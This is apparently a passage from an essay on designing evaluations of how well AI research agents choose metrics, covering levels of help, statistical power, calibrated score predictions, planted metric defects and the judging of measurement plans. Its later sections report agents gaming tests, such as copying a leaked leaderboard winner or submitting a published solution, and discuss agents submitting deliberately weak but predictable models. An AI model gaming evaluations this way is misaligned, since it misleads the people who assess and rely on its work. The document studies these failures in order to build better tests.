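Sealed scores test how well an agent can imitate a measure that people have already chosen. To test how well an agent chooses a measure itself, a tester could give it the same task with different amounts of help. For the news team's summariser, people would read the agent's summaries of the same hidden articles at every level of help and mark unsupported statements and missing main points.

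- **Callable grader:** the agent gets a program that scores its summaries on a separate set of articles, as often as it likes.
- **Named metric:** the agent gets the definition and code of the metric, but has to build its own validation split.
- **Goal only:** the agent reads that readers complain about claims that aren't in the articles, and must fix the problem.

With 20 tasks of this kind, each run five times at each of three levels, the test takes 300 runs. Suppose the average hidden scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows (all numbers are invented).

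| Level | Average hidden score | Loss from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Callable grader | 0.70 | |
| Named metric | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Goal only | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Agents score 0.06 lower when they have to build the split and a further 0.19 lower when they also have to choose the metric. These differences are more reliable if scores vary little between identical runs.

An experiment in *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives an idea of that noise. Agents wrote programs that find the DNA patterns to which certain proteins bind, with ten runs for each version of the agents' instructions. Scores within a version had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so Smith could reliably detect only gaps of 0.063 or more. A gap of 0.029 would have needed 45 runs. With five runs per level, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.09 for a single task. So the test can't show on which tasks the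 loss of 0.06 is real, though it could usually detect a loss of 0.19 on a single task.

Averaging over 20 tasks makes the estimates much more precise. If run-to-run noise were the only uncertainty, the standard error of the average loss would be 0.05 × √(2/5) / √20, or about 0.007, and the loss from withholding the split would be 0.06 give or take 0.014. But that range holds only for these 20 tasks. Generalizing to other research tasks adds uncertainty, because a bad split does much more damage on some tasks than on others. If the true loss varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error rises to about 0.023 and the range becomes 0.01 to 0.11. The tester can then claim that agents lose something when they build their own split, but can't say whether the loss is trivial or large. The loss from withholding the metric would be between 0.14 and 0.24.

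More runs per task would barely narrow these ranges. Doubling the runs per task would cut the standard error from 0.0235 to 0.0229, while spending the same money on 40 tasks instead of 20 would cut it to 0.0166.

The calculation assumes that every task appears at all three levels, so the tester can subtract one level's score from another's on the same task. Tasks differ in difficulty, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the subtraction removes most of that variation. If each level had its own 20 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.064, which is larger than the loss the test is supposed to detect. The tester would then need about seven times as many tasks per level to match the precision of using the same tasks at every level.

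Both losses also depend on the average for the named metric. If bad luck lowered that average by 0.02, the first loss would be 0.02 too large and the second 0.02 too small.

#### What else could cause the losses

The wording of the instructions has to differ between levels of help, and wording alone can change scores. In Smith's experiment, agents given a bare description of the problem scored 0.088 higher than agents given elaborate instructions, although both groups had the same grader. A tester should therefore change as little as possible apart from the help. Zou and colleagues similarly gave every agent the same code editor and score display when they compared agent strategies in FML-bench.

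A goal-only agent that spends six hours building a metric has six fewer hours to improve its model, so it would score lower even if the metric were perfect. To tell whether a bad metric or lost time lowered the scores, the tester could save each goal-only agent's metric and give it to fresh agents as a callable grader. If the fresh agents also score about 0.45, the metric was bad. If they score close to 0.70, the metric was fine and the first agents ran out of time or used it badly. This adds another 100 runs.

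Agents may also remember the usual metric for a field. If an agent asked to outline tumours in scans picks the overlap score used in published papers, that choice shows little judgement. Some tasks should therefore have goals for which the usual metric misleads, as ROUGE does for unsupported claims. The tester should report these tasks separately, because an average loss of 0.19 could come from a loss of 0.05 on ten tasks with a well-known metric and 0.33 on ten without one.

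A vague goal can allow several sound metrics. If the goal is "better summaries", an agent could reasonably improve readability and still score badly on a hidden test of whether the source supports the summary's claims. Before any run begins, experts could list the metrics they would accept, and the tester could then score every submission on all of them. If a submission loses on every accepted metric, the loss is real. Counting only the most favourable metric for each agent would inflate the results, just as taking the best of many noisy scores does.

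#### Has anyone run it?

No published experiment appears to have run this design in full. It needs a lot of compute but is feasible. Chi and colleagues ran 290 attempts in AI4AI-Bench, each taking at most 16 GPU hours, including the final training run. With the same limit, 300 runs would take at most 4,800 GPU hours.

In the closest experiment, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for research agents, and varied how much direction a person gave it. In one setting, the agent chose the subject and method. In another, a person stated in one sentence what to measure. In a third, a person wrote a detailed specification and picked the source material. Li and colleagues then tested each benchmark on Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build it.

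| Benchmark | Direction from a person | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Whether a reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| The same | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas already known to fail | One sentence | 90.7 |
| The same | Detailed | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues count lower model scores as better, because a benchmark that models already pass doesn't show what they lack. More direction gave harder benchmarks. But the undirected result comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so comparing it with the others can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of the subject. The detailed setting supplied both instructions and sources, so either could have produced the gain.

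Another of their experiments handles this better. They let one run build a benchmark for five rounds, then copied it and gave human guidance to only one of the copies. Both copies had the same subject, sources and history, and the guided one ended with the harder benchmark. In the three-level design, a tester could let an agent work for some hours with only the goal, then copy the run and give the metric to one copy.

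### Predicting the hidden score

A tester could also ask the agent, when it submits, to predict its hidden score and give an interval that should contain the score 90% of the time. Counting how often the intervals do so over many runs tests whether the agent knows how far to trust its own validation. This would add almost no compute to an experiment like the 300 runs above, which would produce 100 intervals per level. If an agent's intervals really contain the score 90% of the time, the rate measured over 100 independent runs would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Errors are probably correlated across runs on the same task, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

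Smith's agents did something close to this. Before testing each new program, they had to write down the range in which they expected its score to fall. Across five versions of the instructions, the score landed in the range between 32% and 61% of the time. That is far too low for a 90% interval but about right for a 50% one, so a test has to specify the confidence level. In four of the five versions, most of the scores outside the range fell below it, which is clearer evidence of overconfidence. The agents saw the actual score after each attempt but didn't get better at predicting the next one. Agents that never had to make predictions did no worse on the task.

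In a related experiment, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent read an analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different reanalyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when there was none. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, which suggests the agent was hedging.

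Counting how often intervals hold is easy to game, because the interval from 0 to 1 always holds. The remedy is to charge for width as well as for misses. For a 90% interval from l to u and a hidden score y, a suitable penalty is

(u − l) + 20 × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

An agent that predicts 0.60 to 0.80 and scores 0.70 gets a penalty of 0.20, the width of its interval. One that predicts 0.68 to 0.76 and scores 0.66 gets 0.08 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.48, and one that always predicts 0 to 1 gets 1. Under this rule, the best strategy is to report an honest interval. The factor of 20 applies to 90% intervals, and for a 50% interval it would be 4.

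The tester could also ask for the probability that the submitted version beats the agent's second choice, which is closer to the decision the agent has to make. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that states 70% for everything with one that states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.03, where lower is better.

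Neither rule stops an agent from deliberately submitting a weak model whose score is easy to predict, such as one that always gives the most common answer. The tester should therefore report the agent's predictions next to the hidden scores, and never reward accurate predictions alone.

The design also can't replace the goal-only level, because an agent that doesn't know the hidden metric has no number to predict. It could at most predict which of its versions readers would prefer.

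### Planted defects

Some agents may choose a metric well but accept a bad one from somebody else. To test this, a tester can give some runs a sound metric and others a deliberately broken copy, without mentioning faults to either group. The broken copy might return a perfect score whatever the model predicts, like the scoring function that fooled an agent in the chatbot competition.

Experiments with planted faults have already shown that agents miss many problems, but some of them didn't count false alarms. An evaluation that includes sound copies as controls can score an agent by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. An agent that reports a fault in 16 of 20 broken metrics and 6 of 20 sound ones scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. An agent that always reports a fault scores 0, and so does one that never reports any. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses this rule on 637 pairs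 of a faulty and a clean case, but it tests systems that check agents' work.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound metrics that an agent wrongly reports as flawed, not the share of its reports that are false. If an agent sees 20 sound metrics and files ten reports, two of them false, its false-alarm rate is 10%, but 20% of its reports are false. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), which covers agents that look for bugs in games, makes this distinction and adds that part of a game without a planted bug isn't necessarily a clean case, because it may contain real bugs.

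The same could happen with metrics. In *Infinity Machine*, an agent noticed that two of the benchmark files it was given were identical. If that benchmark had been a control, strict marking would have counted a correct report as a false alarm, so a person has to check every alarm on a control.

Even specialists in auditing disagree about which cases are sound. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a system for auditing agents that operate computers and tests it on an outside challenge. The system accepted 12 of 39 corrupted cases as clean and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 sound ones. Its score, the share of corrupted cases it caught minus the share of sound cases it rejected, is therefore at most 0.69 − 0.19 = 0.50. Nineteen of the challenge's expected answers were also disputed.

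The tester should fix the counting rule before the experiment, because two correct counts of the same results can measure different things. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight automatic checks that look for seven kinds of defect planted in three graders. The checks found every kind of defect in every grader, but they found 56 of 63 on a stricter count that includes unresolved combinations.

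An evaluation is most informative when it tests separately whether an agent notices a fault and whether it can fix it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) does this for programs that agents have written. The experimenters change a program's environment until the program fails, record whether any of its checks raises an alarm, and then ask the agent to repair it without a hint about what changed. They write each change without seeing the checks, so they can't target gaps in them. For a metric, the tester could first see which agents report the defect unprompted, then ask the others whether the score still makes sense. An agent that finds the fault only when asked needs different instructions, while one that still can't find it lacks the ability. The study of Amazon's book recommender could not distinguish these two cases.

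An agent that expects planted defects will look for them harder than it would in ordinary work. Making defects rare reduces this problem but requires more runs. If one metric in ten is broken, the tester needs 200 runs to see 20 broken ones.

### Grading the measurement plan

None of these tests examines the agent's reasons. An expert could review them, along with the agent's choice of proxy, its split, its checks and its stopping rule. Kon and colleagues ran an early version of this in EXP-Bench, but it treats the published paper's design as the only right answer. *ARE-bench* (2026) avoids this by giving the agent a real project in progress, including unfinished files and failed attempts, and grading its next step against a checklist rather than against what the original researcher did next. But writing the checklist still requires human judgement, and according to the paper, a grader may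 miss evidence or give credit for a plausible claim.

A judge that reads only the plan is easy to fool, intentionally or not, because the code may do something simpler, like the keyword check for the careers assistant. The judge also needs the code, the logs and the results. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a judge like this to detect cheating. It can open a run's saved files but can't change or execute them. It must cite the file and lines behind every finding, and a separate check rejects any finding whose citation doesn't exist.

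Reading the files can reveal faults that no score would show. Li and colleagues used Muse Spark to judge the benchmarks, and it found one whose evidence files revealed the answers and another with textbook bugs that the tested models had probably memorised. In a third case, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only the website's home page. Muse Spark had also written these benchmarks, so it may have missed the same faults when judging them as it did when writing them.

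So it's important to test the judge too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four ways of scoring 2,160 records of agents at work and found that they weren't interchangeable. A simple program that uses no language model caught all 11 cases in which an agent committed to an action too early. No automatic method was better at judging whether agents had followed policy than always answering that they had. A tester could check a judge of measurement plans by damaging copies of sound plans (say, by letting one patient's records fall on both sides of the split) and seeing whether the judge marks the damaged copies lower.

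Human experts are the obvious alternative, but they are expensive. If two experts each spent an hour on every one of 300 plans, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers, it would cost $90,000. Having them grade only 30 plans and using their grades to check a model judge would cost $9,000. The experts could still be wrong, which is hardest to check when the goal is vague.

### Does every test need a hidden truth?

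All five designs rely on something the tester knows and the agent doesn't, such as reference scores, hidden data or the location of a defect. Research on an open question has no such answer key. One objection is therefore that these tests measure the skill only on problems where the answer is already known and nobody needs the agent's metric.

Akhbari also calls the proxy-quality gap a system's "evaluative taste". Measuring that gap exactly would require the true quality q, which nobody can compute, and anyone who could compute it would not need an agent with evaluative taste.

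The objection is not decisive, because the answer key doesn't have to be q itself, only a better measurement than the agent can make while it works. AI4AI-Bench scores the agent with a long training run that the agent has no time to do. Human researchers work under the same constraint, since they can try an idea in minutes but may need a day to find out whether it works.

Smith's experiment shows that this kind of delayed answer can expose a bad measure. The agents improved their programs on 15 artificial datasets, and Smith later scored saved versions on 53 sets of real DNA. In one run, the score on the real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then dropped to 0.699 as the agent kept optimising the artificial score. Scores on the real data are also an imperfect measure of a program's quality, but they were close enough to show that the artificial score had stopped tracking it.

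The answer key can also be a result that doesn't exist yet. A tester could have agents choose a first-week measure for a news app, then wait six months to see which readers still subscribe. No agent could have memorised the result or found it online. But the test would be so slow that developers would have replaced the agents by the time it finished.

Testing with planted defects requires even less knowledge. The tester can be certain that a particular part of the metric is broken because they broke it, and they don't need to know what the best metric would be.

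The remaining objection is that an agent might measure well when the answer arrives the next day and badly when it arrives in a year or never. Testers can partly check this by comparing agents on tasks with different delays. If the agents that choose good measures for one-day answers also choose good ones for six-month answers, it becomes more reasonable to trust them on longer problems. Some questions never get an answer, including some of the vague tasks in AI safety research. No score can confirm that the skill transfers to these questions, so people would have to judge the agent's reasoning directly.

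### Training on the test

Developers would be tempted to train agents on a good test of measurement, and Chi and colleagues already have that use in mind for AI4AI-Bench. The agents would earn a reward whenever their metric led to a high score on the tester's hidden metric. They could learn to measure well, or they could learn which metrics testers tend to hide. Learning what testers hide would be metric fixation again, with the test as the metric. Smith similarly worries that rewarding good score predictions would create a second proxy with no necessary connection to better research.

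Agents can exploit a test without being trained to if they can reach its answers. In Smith's experiment, a temporary leak let two agents read the study's leaderboard, and both submitted identical copies of an earlier winner. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks and found signs of this kind of exploitation in 67% of the records from one benchmark. In a task to design a sorting network, the agent submitted a published optimal solution and received full marks.

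Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by running the same task again without the shortcut and subtracting the second score from the first. In the pairs they could compare, the shortcut raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluation could test measurement skill in a similar way, by rewriting a task so that the metric the agent remembers no longer fits the goal and seeing how far its score falls.

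Some tests can stay useful after developers train on others, as long as testers keep whole kinds of task private. For example, testers could let developers train on tasks with leaky splits and mislabelled data, then test whether agents notice metrics that reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that has learned to question its metrics should do well on both the practised and the private kinds, while one that has only learned to pass the practised tests should do well only on those.
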